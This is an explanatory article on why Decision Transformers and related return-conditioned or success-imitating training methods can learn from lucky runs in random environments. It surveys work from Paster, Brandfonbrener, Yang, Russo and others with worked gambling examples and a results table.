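In 2021 researchers introduced the Decision Transformer, which trains the kind of neural network behind language models on records of past runs. It learns to predict each action from the events so far and the return, meaning the total reward still to come. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes running it by setting a target return, letting the model choose an action, subtracting the reward received from the target, and repeating. A low target may reproduce mediocre runs, and a very high one may match nothing in the records.

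The method did well on standard tests, but most of those were deterministic or nearly so. In 2022 several groups examined how it behaves when outcomes depend more on chance.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) begins with a choice between a sure reward of 1 and two gambles. Only one of the gambles can give a reward of 1, which it does half the time, but its average reward is −2.5. If each action appears equally often in the training data, a third of the runs with a reward of 1 come from this gamble and two-thirds from the sure reward. A policy that copies those runs therefore averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17.

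They then tested trained models on this choice and on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to place a piece in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the recorded games came from a player who always used that column. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the player earned 1 for making a 128 tile. The records ranged from 100,000 steps for the gambles to 5 million for 2048. The table compares the Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the average value of each action, and with ESPER, Paster and colleagues' proposed fix. The best possible average is 1 in each task.

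| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best results after tuning the target return, averaged over three training runs. The Connect Four comparison is uncertain because the paper's text gives the Decision Transformer's best average as 0.2, not 0.8. The 2048 result is clearer. Training on all of the records instead of 5% did not change the Decision Transformer's performance, as one would expect if the fault lies in what the model is trained to predict.

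Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved how far a policy can fall short of the return it is asked for. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and a target that falls by each reward received, the shortfall is at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is the smallest share of recorded runs from any one starting point that reach the target, and H is the number of steps. An ambitious target makes α small, so even slight randomness can allow a large shortfall.

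A lower target doesn't always help. In one example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up 1% of the records, while a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the rest. Each accounts for half of the successes, so a policy that copies successes chooses between them evenly and succeeds half the time. The only possible scores are success and failure, so there is no better target to request. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved these results. Their experiments with neural networks used deterministic environments and tested other weaknesses, such as a shortage of high-scoring runs.

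### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a past run reached it gives no extra information about the environment's chance events. The goal of getting a high return usually doesn't meet this condition, because a high return suggests that the chance events were favorable. The goal of taking the gamble does meet it, because knowing that the agent gambled leaves the chance of winning at 10%.

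ESPER puts this into practice in three steps:

- One network sorts the recorded runs into groups by the agent's behaviour, while a second tries to use the group labels to predict what the environment will do next. The first network learns to make the labels useless for that purpose.
- ESPER calculates the average return in each group.
- A policy learns to predict actions from these averages instead of the returns of single runs.

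In the example with the safe action, winning and losing gambles end up in the same group, with an average of 1. The safe runs have an average of 5, and no group has an average of 10. The highest average that can be requested is therefore 5, and requesting it selects the safe action. The method depends on a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and the two networks can be hard to tune because they are trained against each other.

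Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER doesn't deal with randomness in rewards and that it would give two very different behaviours the same label if their average returns were equal. Their method trains the policy on a learned summary of each run's future. The summary may describe the agent's later actions but, given the history and the current action, must contain no information about the next reward or state. When the policy runs, the method samples many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each, and uses the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that, with perfect training and accurate records, these estimates equal the average return the policy actually gets. Limiting how much information the summary contains wouldn't achieve this, because the limit would remove information about actions as readily as information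 about luck.

They tested the method on 1,000 recorded choices from a version of the problem in which the good action is rarely used. The ordinary return-conditioned policy favored neither action, while the new method came close to the best possible result. They also tested it on 100 recorded runs of 100 steps each in FrozenLake, a grid where the agent may slip sideways. The methods performed similarly when the records contained few random actions. When the records were poor, the Decision Transformer did little better than a policy that copied everything, while the new method still performed reasonably well.

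### Imitating success in current systems

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists lucky runs as a basic limitation of Decision Transformers. But developers now train many other systems, including language models, to imitate successful attempts. They sample several answers, keep the good ones and train the model on them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact imitation of successful attempts never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment, provided that "success" is what the designers want to maximise.

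This is compatible with the failures above because asking for a score of 10 uses the wrong definition of success. Under Russo's faithful definition, a run's chance of counting as a success is proportional to its score. If a score of 10 always counts, a safe run counts half the time and a gamble 10% of the time. The successes then contain five safe runs for every gamble, and imitating them raises the average score from 3 to 4.33.

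Russo also shows that the relative improvement in a single choice exactly equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. Here that is 0.04 / 0.09, or 44%. When the actions succeed at nearly the same rate, the policy hardly changes. With success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, one round closes only 1% of the gap between choosing evenly and always choosing the better action.

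Developers often count only runs above a threshold as successes, because this separates the actions more sharply. Russo illustrates the danger of setting the threshold too high with an example of 100 actions. One has an average score of 0.9 with little variation, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often score close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds improve the policy more than the faithful definition does, but very high ones select the volatile actions and make the policy worse than it was at the start.

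Repeating the process can correct an overcautious first step, but it can't fix a bad success threshold. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated imitation under a faithful definition of success converges on the best policy among the actions the starting policy sometimes takes. In the example, the average rises to 4.33, 4.85 and 4.97 over three rounds. If only a score of 10 counts as success, the policy drops the safe action in the first round and never tries it again.

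A successful run reflects both good actions and luck, and imitation, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck". Text generation removes one source of luck because each new word is added to the text, so the same words always lead to the same state. But when a language model trades shares or negotiates with people, the same action can lead to different results. Training such a model on the most profitable 1% of its trading runs could teach it to take large risks.

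### Dividing by the number of successes

Some training methods for language models use the same division that makes conditional objectives exploitable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates, for each attempt, the adjustment that would make it more likely. Ordinary training adds up the adjustments from successful attempts and divides by the total number of attempts, while the paper's method divides by the number of successes.

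The division is harmless here because the result estimates how to increase the logarithm of the success rate. For a single problem, the logarithm is highest where the success rate is highest, so failures still count against the policy. Across many problems, the division gives more weight to those the model rarely solves.

Another form of rescaling does cause errors when outcomes are random. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models trained to predict chance events with GRPO, a popular method, became highly overconfident, while two other methods gave well-calibrated predictions. The paper attributes the overconfidence to the way GRPO normalises rewards, which is a different fault from selecting lucky runs.

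*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method designed to favour rare high scores. It maximises the average logarithm of the chance of exceeding each possible score. Favouring high scores makes sense if users can generate many answers and keep the best. Ten tries at the gamble yield at least one score of 10 about 65% of the time, so the best of ten averages about 6.5, compared with 5 for ten safe choices.

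Ramasubramanian and colleagues assume that the same answer always earns the same reward, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The gamble doesn't meet this assumption. If designers applied the objective to it anyway, the best policy would gamble about 56% of the time and average only 2.8 per attempt.

### Robots that condition on better-than-expected actions

Current robot models condition instead on an action's advantage, which is how much better things go after the action than predicted. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first train a network to predict how well an attempt will go from each point onwards, then use its predictions to estimate the advantage of each recorded action. The robot's model trains on all the recorded actions, each labelled as having positive or negative advantage, and the robot then runs with the label set to positive.

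This method more than doubled completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. *ALIGN* (2026) extends the approach by training a model to predict the label directly.

Subtracting the prediction removes the advantage of starting in a lucky situation, but luck after the action is harder to remove. In the example, the predicted score before the choice is 3, so the safe action has an advantage of 2 and the gamble has a true advantage of −2. With exact advantages, the robot would never gamble. But if it estimates each advantage from a single recorded attempt, a winning gamble appears to have an advantage of 7 and is labeled positive. The robot would then gamble about 9% of the time, or every time if only advantages above 2 counted as positive. Amin and colleagues tested their robots on practical tasks and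 didn't vary the amount of luck separately, so we can't tell from their results how much of this error remains.
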